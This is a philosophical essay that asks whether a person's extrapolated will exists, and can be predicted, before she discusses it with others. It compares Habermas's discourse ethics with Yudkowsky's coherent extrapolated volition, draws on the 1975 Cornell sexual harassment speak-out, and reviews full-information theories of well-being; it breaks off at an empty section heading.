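# Preferences formed in discussion and the problem of extrapolating a person's will in advance

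## What is claimed, and the three problems it raises

An extrapolated will is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as more knowledge and more time to think. Political philosophers appeal to a similar idea when they defend a principle by arguing that people would accept it if they reasoned well, whether or not anyone has asked them. Since 2004 some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed extrapolated will as the goal for a machine powerful enough to reshape the world. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, gave a reason to doubt that anyone can work out such a will in advance. He held that people revise the terms in which they understand their needs as they argue with others, so their interests are not settled before the discussion begins.

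If he was right, it may be hard to know before a discussion what people would want after it. There may also be no definite answer, or knowing it may not give anyone the right to act on it. Different evidence bears on each of these three problems.

### Extrapolated will and coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the essay that brought the idea into AI research, opens with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred said but does not help him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. The extrapolated Fred differs from the real one only in this belief, and both want the diamond.

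Yudkowsky then asks a harder question: what would Fred want the code of an AI to look like if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers? To answer, Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

The essay proposes that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity's extrapolated wills agree on, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky describes this as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". He explains the last condition by saying that the machine should not work out the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably influence one another,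 and some of that influence makes them kinder. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but thinks it is no more intractable than one person's will.

A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. A single mind could in principle be extrapolated fully in each direction without interacting with anyone else. The list includes nothing equivalent to the clause about growing up together.

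### Habermas's terms

Habermas came to the subject from moral and political theory. In essays from the 1980s and 1990s, he developed discourse ethics, an account of how people can justify a norm to everyone it affects.

A need interpretation is the description a person uses to understand what she needs or wants, and she draws it from a language and culture she shares with others. Someone who dreads going to work may think she needs a thicker skin, or that she needs a law against what her boss does. Her dread is the same either way, but what she asks for depends on how she interprets it.

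Habermas uses "discourse" to mean argument in which people test claims by reasons alone and everyone affected is free to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of its rules. Anyone able to speak and act may join, question any assertion, introduce a new one, or express attitudes, desires and needs, and no coercion, internal or external, may stop them. Few real conversations come close to this. Most are discussions in the ordinary sense, often rushed, lopsided, or closed to some of the people they concern.

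Principle (U), for universalization, is the moral test in Habermas's discourse ethics. A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. The test depends on people's interests, but anyone in a discourse may question what a speaker says about her own needs, so those interests may change during the discussion.

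Habermas contrasted this with Immanuel Kant's test, which I can carry out alone by considering whether I could will my own rule of action as a law for everyone. Kant's test is an example of monological idealization, in which one mind works out by its own reasoning what people would want or accept. Dialogical idealization defines what they would want or accept as the result of an exchange among them.

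The two are harder to separate than their names suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Christopher McMahon. If "all agree" means only that separate judgements concur, people could reach those judgements one by one. If it means a single joint judgement, each person has to suspend her own until everyone else has judged, which McMahon thinks is incoherent. CEV combines the two in another way, since Yudkowsky defines the outcome partly by how people would affect one another but has one machine work out that outcome in a model.

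### Carmita Wood and the women at Cornell

In 1966 Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, and five years later she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her. Under the stress, she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked her why, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The department refused her unemployment benefits, and refused them again on appeal. Clanchy (2023) tells this story in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, drawing on Susan Brownmiller's memoir and other histories.

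In 1975 Wood asked Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell, for help. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker 2005) documents what followed. The women in Farley's class had been talking about their own jobs since the previous autumn, and she had realized that every one of them had at some point quit or lost a job over men's behaviour. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, planned a public "speak-out" and needed a name for its subject. According to Erin Blakemore, writing for the History Channel, the women brainstormed one at a meeting with Wood and others, and considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". About 275 women attended the speak-out on 4 May 1975, and some twenty of them testified.

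Several speakers in the transcript, Working Women United Institute's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), redescribe their own past. Kate Harps, a secretary, had dated her boss and then stopped, after which he found fault with her typing and her clothes. She had blamed her own inability to cope with him. Hearing other women talk, she said, she was beginning to feel that "it's them, and it's the way it's set up". Wood's daughter, Angela Faust, had helped a man build a business, and he then told her that she could be his girlfriend or his partner but not both. She said she realized what was happening to her by listening to the women at an earlier planning meeting. Harps's change of mind shows what it means to revise a need interpretation, since she had thought she needed to cope better and now thought the workplace needed to change.

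It is less certain that Wood herself went through such a change. Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" for a wrong that people suffer when unequal power distorts the shared means of understanding social experience, and Wood is her central example. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker claimed that Wood herself could not fully understand her treatment. Clanchy notes that several later writers have replied that a woman who takes her trouble to a feminist group seems to have understood it well. On that reading, Wood lacked only a word that the official would have recognized.

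Wood's statements give some support to each. She had resisted the professor for years, so she must have known before any meeting that she objected. But at the speak-out she said "I thought I was alone", and she described sexual intimidation as an intolerable working condition that women could change as they had changed the rape laws. Her view of what kind of problem it was seems to have changed, since a few months earlier she had given the official a personal reason.

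### What Wood wanted before the meeting

Suppose someone had tried to extrapolate Wood's will in the autumn of 1974. They could easily have found, without any discussion, that she wanted the professor to stop and wanted an income. By the following May she also wanted new laws, and wanted women to organize against a type of conduct that now had a name. It is much harder to say whether the Wood of 1974 already wanted these things, in the sense in which Fred already wanted box B.

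A defender of monological idealization can answer that Wood did not know that most of the women around her had been through the same thing. If told, she would have asked for the right remedy, just as Fred would ask for the right box. Her remark that she had thought she was alone fits this answer well.

This fact is unlike the location of a diamond. To count the women who had been through "the same thing", someone must first decide what counts as the same, and in Ithaca that was still open. Harps recalled that Cornell's director of personnel had wanted to know only whether her boss was touching her, which he was not. Susan Madar told the speak-out that employers had passed her over because men did not find her attractive, and she counted that as sexual harassment too. Mary Shelley, a secretary in the psychology department, counted the fear that her career there could go nowhere because she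 was a lesbian. The women were deciding what the concept covered as they testified. A complete list of incidents at Cornell would not have settled that for them, though a very careful person thinking alone with the same list might have reached the same definition.

The speak-out also differed greatly from discourse in Habermas's sense. His rules let anyone question any assertion, but the organizers asked the audience not to comment on or challenge what a speaker said, and no employer or accused man spoke. Although the case is good evidence that people revise their interpretations of their needs when they are with others, it does little to show what they would have concluded after an ideal argument.

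### Prediction, indeterminacy and authority

A discussion is admissible if it meets the stated ideal conditions, and many different discussions may meet them. Perhaps every admissible discussion would have brought Wood to the same view, and nobody in 1974 could have said which. The prediction problem is that the outcome of a discussion may be fixed but impossible to know beforehand. The problem looks severe where the outcome includes a new concept, because a forecaster would have had to think of the concept of sexual harassment to predict that the women would think of it. The relevant evidence is how accurately other people, formal models or computer simulations can predict where a group will end up, and whether their predictions are better than assuming that nobody will change her mind.

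The indeterminacy problem is that there may be no single outcome to know before the discourse takes place. One source is path dependence, where the result varies with the order of events, such as who speaks first. Baker's history contains some suggestive examples of how differently people approached sexual harassment. A second group, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, formed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Its founders had worked at a rape crisis centre and often treated sexual harassment as violence against women. Several members traced it to capitalism and racism as well as patriarchy, while Farley blamed patriarchy. They also doubted that the courts would help, while the Ithaca group looked mainly to the law. Before either group existed, individual women had begun to sue their employers for sex discrimination, and two of them, both Black, had initially complained of race discrimination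 as well.

So women with similar experiences came to understand them differently after discussing them with different people. This is not proof, because none of these exchanges met Habermas's conditions, better argument might have brought the groups together, and the Cambridge women themselves used the term "sexual harassment". Researchers could get stronger evidence by putting the same question to many separate groups drawn from the same population, or by using formal models in which they change only the order of speakers. Philosophical argument is also needed to decide whether "what would they have concluded?" has an answer when the stated conditions allow several conclusions.

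Yudkowsky's essay does not separate these two problems. His measure of uncertainty, which he calls spread, covers cases where an extrapolated will is "unpredictable, intractable, or random". The difference may hardly matter for a machine that must act now, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes that more computing power will help, because computing power can reduce ignorance of an outcome only if that outcome exists.

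The authority problem concerns what a forecast entitles anyone to do. Even a known outcome may not bind people who took no part in reaching it. Habermas's wording leaves some room for dispute, since his early statement of discourse ethics requires that norms "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of all as participants in a discourse, and a correct forecast might seem to satisfy the "could". Yudkowsky also takes the worry seriously, at least among humans, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. The relevant evidence is mostly argument about consent and authorization, because surveys can show whether people accept a decision made without them but not whether it binds them.

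Each problem can arise without the other two. Suppose that all admissible discussions among the Ithaca women end in the same demand, but the reasoning that leads to it is too long for anyone to foresee. Suppose also that the women have agreed in advance to let a delegate act on that demand, whatever it turns out to be. The only problem then is that the delegate doesn't know what the demand will be.

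Suppose instead that the result depends on who speaks first. If Wood opens, the group settles on "harassment" and goes to court; if a rape crisis worker opens, it settles on "coercion" and sets up a telephone hotline. Even if a forecaster knows all this perfectly and the women have agreed to live with either result, there is no single demand that they would make.

Wood's later life helps illustrate the authority problem on its own. In *Woman Alone*, Wood (1975) wrote that after she went public, some people thought she had made the whole thing up, her little boy had to defend her at school, and one prospective employer told her it could not hire anyone involved in such a controversy. She still thought going public was worth it. Suppose a friend had known for certain, the winter before, that Wood would choose to go public once she had talked with Farley's group, and had given her name to the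 newspapers without asking. Wood would still have had a complaint, even though there was only one outcome to predict and the friend had predicted it correctly.

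## Habermas on why needs must be interpreted with others

Habermas set social theorists a task that looks a lot like extrapolation ten years before he published his best-known argument that nobody can revise her needs alone. In *Legitimation Crisis*, first published in German in 1973, Habermas (1976) tried to explain how modern states keep or lose their citizens' belief that the state deserves obedience. One chapter deals with what entitles a critic to claim that a social arrangement goes against people's interests when those people accept it.

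### The theorist's question

Habermas starts from what he calls generalizable interests, meaning needs that people can come to share by talking about them. Some norms express such interests and would win everyone's agreement in a discourse, while others last only because somebody has the power to keep them in place. An ideology, in his sense, is a set of beliefs that makes a norm look legitimate and keeps people from discussing whether it is.

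Habermas suggests that a theorist see past an ideology by comparing a society's norms with those its members would have settled on in discourse. She asks how the members, at a given stage of economic development, would have interpreted their needs together and with binding effect, and which norms they would have accepted. She assumes that they organize their common life through discourse and know enough about the constraints on it.

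Yudkowsky's proposal is similar, although he wanted instructions for a machine and Habermas wanted a standard for criticism. Both imagine people who know more and influence one another. Habermas changes people less, leaving them at their own stage of history with the minds and characters they have.

The political sociologist Claus Offe had surveyed easier ways of finding interests that people do not voice, and Habermas rejects several of them. One is to start from a fixed list of human needs and count those a society leaves unmet. Habermas replies that no theory of human drives has made such a list plausible or testable. Even psychoanalysis, which he thinks is the best developed, cannot predict how far aggressive and sexual drives vary. Another way is to infer people's interests from their class position, but this assumes the class rule that the theorist set out to demonstrate. A third is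 for the theorist to set goals for the society herself, but then her choice is arbitrary.

He proposes instead a "representatively simulated discourse", in which a theorist picks out groups whose interests conflict, or would conflict if the groups recognised them, and works through the argument they would have. If there is no open conflict, the theorist first has to imagine one sharp enough to make each group see its interests and press them. In a factory where nobody has ever gone on strike, she would imagine a strike, write down what each side would demand, and then ask which demands both sides could accept for good reasons.

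The procedure assumes that the interests people show in open conflict "coincide sufficiently" with those they would express in discourse. Habermas calls this assumption empirical, but it is hard to reconcile with his own account of discourse a few pages earlier. He holds there that an agreement reached in discourse is free of deception because the participants discuss even their interpretations of their needs. In such a discussion, a striker who demands higher pay may decide, after arguing with people from the other shift, that her real complaint was the speed of the production line. The theorist would then have drawn a misleading list of interests from the imagined strike. Habermas offers no way to tell whether the two sets of interests coincide sufficiently.

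Habermas's account of bargaining raises a similar difficulty. He thinks a compromise between workers and employers is justified only if the two sides have roughly equal power and the interests at stake cannot be generalized. People can test the second condition only through discourse. If they skip it, they may compromise on something they could have agreed on, which is one form of what he calls a pseudo-compromise. To tell which of a society's disputes are real conflicts of interest, an outsider therefore needs to know how a discussion would go.

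In 1973, Habermas allowed theorists to extrapolate by simulating a discourse, but he treated the result as only a hypothesis. Theorists could support it indirectly, by using it to predict what people would fight about, but only a discourse among the people concerned could confirm it directly. He treated the difficulty as a prediction problem that a real discussion could in principle resolve. He did not raise the indeterminacy problem, and wrote as if there were one answer to how people would have interpreted their needs.

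### The argument from shared values

*Legitimation Crisis* takes it more or less for granted that people interpret their needs together. Habermas gave a reason in *Discourse Ethics*, the essay of 1983 in which he also set out principle (U). The reasoning takes up only a few lines there, and it is easier to test in steps:

1. A person grasps what she needs only under some description.
2. She interprets her needs in the light of cultural values, such as ideas of a decent job or a good daughter.
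3. Those values belong to traditions that she shares with other people.
4. Nobody can revise on her own what she shares with others.
5. So nobody can revise, on her own, the values by which she interprets her needs.

Habermas leaves the fourth step unstated, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Take Ruth, who looks after a father with dementia and has not slept through a night for months. A doctor can establish that she is exhausted without asking what she values, but it is harder to say what she needs. If she thinks that a good daughter does this work gladly, she may conclude that she needs more patience. If she thinks of it as labour that somebody ought to share or pay for, she may conclude that she needs help from her brother or from a public service. In either case, she interprets her need using an idea she learned from other people.

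The argument also assumes that reasons can change an idea like Ruth's, which many philosophers had denied. As Habermas reads Max Weber and Karl Popper, they thought argument about values could only check whether a person's values are consistent and whether she can achieve her goals. A simple extrapolation does much the same, since it corrects someone's facts and removes her contradictions but leaves her basic values alone. Habermas thought Weber and Popper's view rested on too narrow an idea of argument. If the only good arguments are deductive, no argument can take a person beyond the premises she already holds. But people also persuade one another with what he calls substantial arguments, which give someone grounds to accept or drop a claim without proving it from her existing beliefs.

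Habermas, in *Moral development and ego identity*, had already fitted this idea into a theory of how people mature. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had described six stages of moral reasoning. In the last, which is roughly Kant's, a person tests principles for herself and takes everyone's needs as given. Habermas added a seventh stage, in which people also discuss how to interpret their needs. He gave art a role in this, because a novel or a film can supply words for a feeling that someone could not previously express. That suggests that a model of discussion based only on argument is incomplete. Ruth might learn more about what she needs from a film about a family like hers than from an hour of debate.

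### The argument from correction

The passage in *Discourse Ethics* gives a separate reason for real participation, which is that people tend to distort one another's interests when they think on one another's behalf. Ruth's brother may sincerely but wrongly believe that she likes having their father at home. The best protection against this mistake is for Ruth to be there to contradict him. Habermas holds that, in this practical sense, each person is the last judge of what is in her own interest.

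This argument from correction would hold even if Ruth's needs had been the same since childhood, because her brother could still get them wrong. Even if he understood her perfectly, both of them may have picked up a bad idea of what daughters owe their fathers, so the argument from shared values would still apply. A forecaster who never misread anyone would avoid the worry about distortion, at least as far as accuracy goes, but would still have to work out how Ruth's values might change.

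The two arguments also conflict. On the argument from correction, Ruth has the last word about her needs, while on the argument from shared values, anyone may criticize her account of them. A condition in *Legitimation Crisis* suggests how Habermas could keep both: he requires an interpretation of needs "in which each individual must be able to recognize what he wants". Other people may argue that Ruth needs help, whatever she thinks about her patience, but they succeed only when she recognizes her own want in what they propose.

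Habermas had reason to insist that needs be interpreted with others. In the late 1960s he took psychoanalysis as a model of how people free themselves from self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that analyst and patient do not meet as equals, so their relationship is a poor model for political emancipation. Habermas himself held social criticism to the standard that "in Enlightenment there are only participants". A theorist who correctly identifies Ruth's real needs but merely informs her of them fails to meet that standard.

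### Which questions change what people need

In *Justification and Application*, an essay collection published in English in 1993, Habermas divides practical questions into pragmatic, ethical and moral ones. Ruth asks a pragmatic question when she looks for the cheapest night nurse near her house. She knows what she wants and needs only facts to work out how to get it. Fred's choice between the two boxes, in Yudkowsky's example, is pragmatic in the same way.

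Habermas uses "ethical" in a narrower sense than usual, for questions about what life is good for me, or for us, given who we are. Ruth asks an ethical question when she wonders whether she could move her father into a home and still be the daughter she wants to be. To answer it, she has to go back over her own history and the tradition she grew up in, and she may come to see her needs differently. She asks a moral question when she considers how families and the state should divide the care of old people, because everyone affected must be able to accept the answer. Principle (U) applies only to moral questions.

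People revise their needs mostly when they discuss ethical questions, which concern what their values mean to them. Moral discussion can also force a change, because a person who offers her need to others as a reason has to describe it in terms they could take up. The Erlangen School, a group of German philosophers Habermas discusses, held that moral argument obliges each participant to turn her subjective desires into ones that everybody could have. Oswald Schwemmer, a member of the school, added that participants should see the changed desires as fulfilling their original ones. Habermas thought the structure of discourse made a separate principle of this kind unnecessary. Schwemmer's addition is still a useful check on any claim to have found a person's extrapolated will, because it rules out a process that merely replaces her desires with different ones.

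The division creates some trouble for the argument from shared values. A person can get a long way by herself with an ethical question about her own life. Friends may help Ruth by noticing what she overlooks, but she can decide what being a daughter means to her without involving everyone affected by elder care. Habermas requires a discourse among all those affected only where a norm for all of them is at stake. So his case for universal participation is often weakest on the questions that change people's needs most.

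Habermas has a better case where people have to judge one another's needs. He traces Kant's confidence in solitary moral judgement partly to a failure to separate ethical questions from pragmatic ones (Habermas, 1998). He argues that Kant thought unhistorically and overlooked the traditions in which people form their identities, and so could assume that anyone can project herself into everyone else's situation. If Ruth's neighbour grew up in a family where nobody distinguished a daughter's life from her parents' lives, Ruth will not learn what the neighbour needs by imagining herself, with her own values, in the neighbour's place.

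### Who does the interpreting

Habermas's wording suggests that the values by which people interpret their needs belong to everyone. Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, doubted that everyone has an equal share in them. In *Struggle over Needs* (1989) she argues that people fight over what a need is and who has the power to define it, as well as whether to satisfy it. Nearly everyone agrees that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but not on whether that means leaving them undisturbed over a warm-air vent, giving them a bed in a temporary hostel, or finding them a permanent home. Each answer leads to further questions about jobs, rents and taxes.

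Fraser complains that people debating welfare usually treat these interpretations as given and argue only about provision. They don't ask who is interpreting the needs, or from what position. Officials, professionals and social movements have different vocabularies, and a society's institutions take some more seriously than others. Fraser's example is shelters for battered women. In the early shelters, which activists ran, women talked with one another and often stopped blaming themselves for their husbands' violence. When local governments began to fund shelters, they brought in social workers, who tended to treat the women as clients with psychological problems. Both groups were interpreting the needs of women in the same situation, but the professionals had the budget and the official forms.

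Carmita Wood met the same obstacle at the unemployment office, and Fraser lists "sexual harassment" among the terms that feminists coined to make a need public. Fraser's point weakens the inference that we share values because they belong to a tradition. A tradition may contain an interpretation that helps Ruth, for instance in a trade union pamphlet, but the social worker assessing her case may never have heard of it.

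Fraser's point also applies to the theorist Habermas describes in *Legitimation Crisis*. To simulate a discourse, that theorist has to decide which groups take part and what they would argue about. In 1950, a careful theorist simulating a dispute over pay might have included employers and male workers but left out the wives whose unpaid housework kept those workers fed. Habermas asks for groups that a theorist can separate "non-arbitrarily", but a theorist who lacks the idea that housework is work has no reason to treat the wives as a separate group.

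Fraser still thinks some interpretations of needs are better than others. She judges them by how democratic and fair the process that produced them was, and by whether accepting them would put some groups at a disadvantage. The first criterion is close to Habermas's view, but the second lets a critic reject the outcome of an inclusive discussion.

### Can one person revise a shared value?

The weakest point of Habermas's 1983 argument is its unstated premise that nobody can revise alone what she shares with others. This is true if "revise" means changing what the community accepts, since Ruth cannot by herself change what her town expects of daughters. But she can come to think that the town is wrong. She got her idea of a good daughter from other people, but that does not show that she needs them present to criticize it. A mathematician who learns a proof from colleagues may still find a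 mistake in it alone.

Jeremy Bentham, for example, revised a value of his culture without any exchange in which others could revise it with him. In about 1785 he wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. Hardly anyone around him would say so in public, and the essay stayed unpublished until 1978. He was not completely isolated, because he could answer the books of Montesquieu and Voltaire point by point, but neither of them could reply.

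Christopher McMahon's point that people can reach the same judgement separately leads to a similar conclusion. Other people supply Ruth with facts and arguments that she would have missed, but if she already had them all, she would not need the meeting. Joseph Heath makes a different objection in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001). He agrees with Habermas that people can argue rationally about their desires, but he sees no guarantee that they will end up agreeing.

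A defender might look for help in Habermas's philosophy of language. According to the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), which contains his 1971 Princeton lectures, Habermas follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that no one can follow a rule in isolation. Following a rule, such as the rule for using a word, means doing something that another person could check. Since Ruth needs words to interpret her needs, she depends on a public language. This seems right, but it requires only that someone else could in principle check her usage. Ruth can still think hard about the word "daughter" when she is alone.

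William Rehg offers a better defence in *Insight and Solidarity* (1994), arguing that one person's insight into a moral norm depends on other people's. Suppose Ruth believes that grown children should share the care of their parents equally, and that this would be good for everyone concerned. The norm must also satisfy her brother's needs, as he would understand them after hearing the arguments, so she cannot be fully convinced until she knows that he would be. He depends on her in the same way. He may also change his mind about what he needs when he hears her describe her nights, and she may describe them differently after hearing about his debts.

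Rehg's argument shows why Ruth cannot work out her side and her brother's separately and then combine them. It does not show that the two must actually meet. A thinker who knew both of them well enough could follow each change and the other's response to it, but she would then be working out a conversation in her own head, which is a dialogical idealization in the previous section's terms. Habermas comes close to conceding that this is possible when he remarks that his theory imposes a greater burden of justification on the "isolated judging subject" than Kant's test did, since this implies that a person can judge in isolation.

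### Ideal agreement and real discussion

Habermas's definition of a valid norm creates a further difficulty. He insists on real argument among the people affected, but he defines validity by an agreement under ideal conditions, which real arguments do not meet. In *Legitimation Crisis* he counts a norm as resting on rational consensus if people *would* reach that consensus, should a discourse become possible. Suppose Ruth's town holds a public meeting on the care of old people, three landlords do most of the talking, and everyone votes to close the day centre. If validity depends on the ideal agreement, the meeting is only rather poor evidence of what that agreement would be, and a careful simulation might provide better evidence. If validity depends on the meeting's actual outcome, the landlords in effect decide what is valid, because they dominated the discussion.

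Thomas McCarthy raises the same point in the introduction to his English translation of *Legitimation Crisis*. People need criteria for telling a true consensus from one that only looks free. If they cannot tell the difference, he writes, Habermas's turn to communication leaves him with many of the problems that troubled the earlier Frankfurt School, the German social theorists whose work Habermas continued.

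Albrecht Wellmer, a philosopher who had worked with Habermas, went further in *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986). He argued that people call an agreement rational because they find the reasons for it good, so the agreement cannot be what makes the reasons good. He also thought that principle (U) is too demanding for finite people, who would have to foresee how the general observance of a norm affects every person in every situation. And he doubted that people could want to reach the ideal conditions, because speakers who had overcome every misunderstanding and disagreement would no longer need to talk.

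Habermas replied that he was describing assumptions people already make when they argue in earnest. A landlord who tries to convince Ruth by argument while preventing her from answering undermines his own attempt. People in a bad discussion can therefore appeal to conditions that the others have implicitly accepted. The introduction to the Princeton lectures explains that, on this reading, the ideal gives people a standard for spotting where an actual discussion falls short. Every actual agreement, including the vote on the day centre, stays open to challenge.

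This is a good answer to the complaint that the ideal is useless. It gives less support to the claim that real discussion comes first, since a theorist who simulates the town's argument can appeal to the same standard and may leave out the landlords' bullying. But a real meeting includes Ruth herself, who can reject a mistaken account of what she needs.

A narrower form of Habermas's claim survives these tests, though the stronger form, that a single thinker can never revise a shared value, does not. What a person would think she needs can depend on what other people would say to her and how she would reply. When it does, an extrapolation that improves each mind separately and then compares the results is likely to go wrong, even if it gets every fact right. The extrapolator has to predict how the discussion would go, and until the people concerned have had it, the prediction is only a hypothesis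 about how they would interpret their needs. Habermas said the same in 1973 about the theorist in his own account.

In *Truth and Justification* (1999), partly in response to Wellmer, Habermas gave up the idea that factual truth consists in agreement under ideal conditions, since even the best-placed inquirers may be wrong about the world. He kept the idea for moral norms, holding that a norm's rightness consists only in the fact that people would accept it in an ideal discourse. A theorist therefore cannot check her simulated discourse against an independent moral fact. If two admissible discussions of elder care would end in incompatible norms, each with everyone's free agreement, nothing further in Habermas's account would make one of the norms right.

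## Philosophical arguments on whether an idealized will exists before the discussion

Even if a group could freely agree on either of two incompatible norms, each member might still have a settled good of her own. She does under the full-information account of well-being, on which a person's good is what she would want, or want for herself, if she knew all the facts that bear on her choices. If the account is right, Carmita Wood had an extrapolated will in the autumn of 1974 whether or not she ever met Lin Farley, and talking with other women could at most have helped her find it.

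### The full-information account

Richard Brandt gave the account an influential form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He described a treatment, cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called a desire rational if it survives this treatment. If a man wants to be a surgeon only because his mother admired doctors, and the desire fades once he has pictured a surgeon's working day often enough, it was not rational. Brandt restricted the facts to those available at the time, meaning the science of the day, public evidence, and logic.

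A fully informed Wood would not want to look up New York's rules on unemployment benefit, since she would already know them, but she would want the real Wood to look them up. To allow for such differences, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what her informed self would want her actual self to want. In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) hoped this definition would "harden up values", so that claims about a person's good could be as factual as claims about her health.

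Railton's best-known example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk, although clear liquids would help him and milk would not. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances settle what an informed Lonnie would want him to drink. Those facts hold whatever Lonnie thinks and whether or not he discusses them. He may even learn to want clear liquids by accident, if he happens to drink some and feels better.

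Lonnie is an easy case because he already wants to be well and is wrong only about the means. Zhuang tests Railton's account on things people want for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, not knowing that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang sees three ways to decide whether an informed David would want him to go. If observers must already know that music is good for David, the account is circular. If they infer the answer from his present tastes, his good depends on his state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If they infer it from the tastes he would acquire with more information, it is unclear why those tastes should matter to David, who has no feeling for music now.

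Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why philosophers find the full-information account appealing anyway. If a theory separates a person's good from her motives, it is hard to explain why she should take any interest in that good. The full-information account keeps the two connected while allowing that she can be wrong about what is good for her.

### One adviser and many lives

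Brandt's treatment requires the person to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that she can represent the same facts in many ways, and that these representations may affect her differently. Wood could learn what the professor had done to other women from a personnel file, a colleague's story or a film. All three might be accurate and still leave her with different desires, so Brandt needs a reason to call one of them ideal.

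In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) doubts that anyone could take in the required information. To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it, and a written description may not be enough. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute by the writer Gwern, describes two ways an adviser might live the lives herself. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But then she would bring memories of a city career to a life in a remote village, and would not find out what the village is like for someone who has known nothing else. Alternatively, she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover her memories at the end. Her judgement of a life may then depend on when she makes it, and the account does not specify which judgement counts.

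Gwern also collects replies. Stephen Campbell points out that people make rough comparisons all the time, even between flavours of ice cream, and thinks a rough ranking of lives is good enough. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking up its point of view. Gwern also objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could supply.

These are good replies to the claim that no adviser is possible, but they do not show that all equally good advisers would agree. One commenter on Gwern's summary accepts that the advisers may disagree. He suggests that if some of the closest well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, neither life is better for her and the two are incomparable. On this view, a person's good exists before any discussion but has gaps.

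Rosati (1995) makes a related argument about character in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who tries liquorice ice cream keeps the tastes she had, but someone who chooses a way of life also chooses which of her sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel similarly writes, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

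Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments do not apply to an account that gives a person only the knowledge she is capable of having. This retreat is sensible, but it makes a person's good depend on what she can learn, and people learn much of that from one another.

### Why idealize, and in which way

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why the full-information account should appeal to better-informed desires. People check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If showing noon made it noon, they would have no such reason to check, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Defenders of the account usually hold that informed desires make things good rather than merely detect what is already good. Enoch thinks they have therefore given up the natural reason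 for requiring the desires to be informed.

In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako uses an analogy with colour to argue that idealizing can make sense without an independent truth to detect. Even if a thing's being yellow consists in its looking yellow to people, they still need to look at it in suitable light. But people mostly agree about which light is suitable for judging colours, and they agree much less about which conditions are suitable for judging what they want.

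The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on this second difficulty in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He begins with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in one place in its code. They can make the robot cleverer and check that the goal stays the same. Humans have no single place where their goals are written, only desires, judgements and habits that often conflict, and an idealization procedure has to turn these into a consistent set of values. Since those values do not exist until the procedure is finished, nobody can use them to check whether it has gone wrong.

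Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy to show how idealizing a person might go wrong. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors and can explain its appeal only as "kind of like happiness". The present Joe would rather have a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something wonderful, or he may have lost touch with everything Joe cares about, and Carlsmith doubts that there has to be an answer as to which.

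He considers several ways to choose the right procedure. Full information seems neutral, but the order in which someone learns things may affect what she ends up wanting, and no amount of information would determine how she should weigh conflicting wants. She could instead use whatever procedure she now favours, but she may be torn about that too, and she could not find out that she had favoured a bad one. Leaving the choice to her idealized self is circular, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

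In one of his examples, a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, but it regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she would consider it insight. The facts about the novel do not decide whether her idealized self should read it, because she may know exactly what effect it would have on her and still be unsure whether to want that effect.

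Carlsmith grants that different idealization procedures might converge, or agree on enough to be useful. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. So he has shown that nobody has a good argument for one procedure over its rivals, but he hasn't shown how much their results differ.

### What other people add

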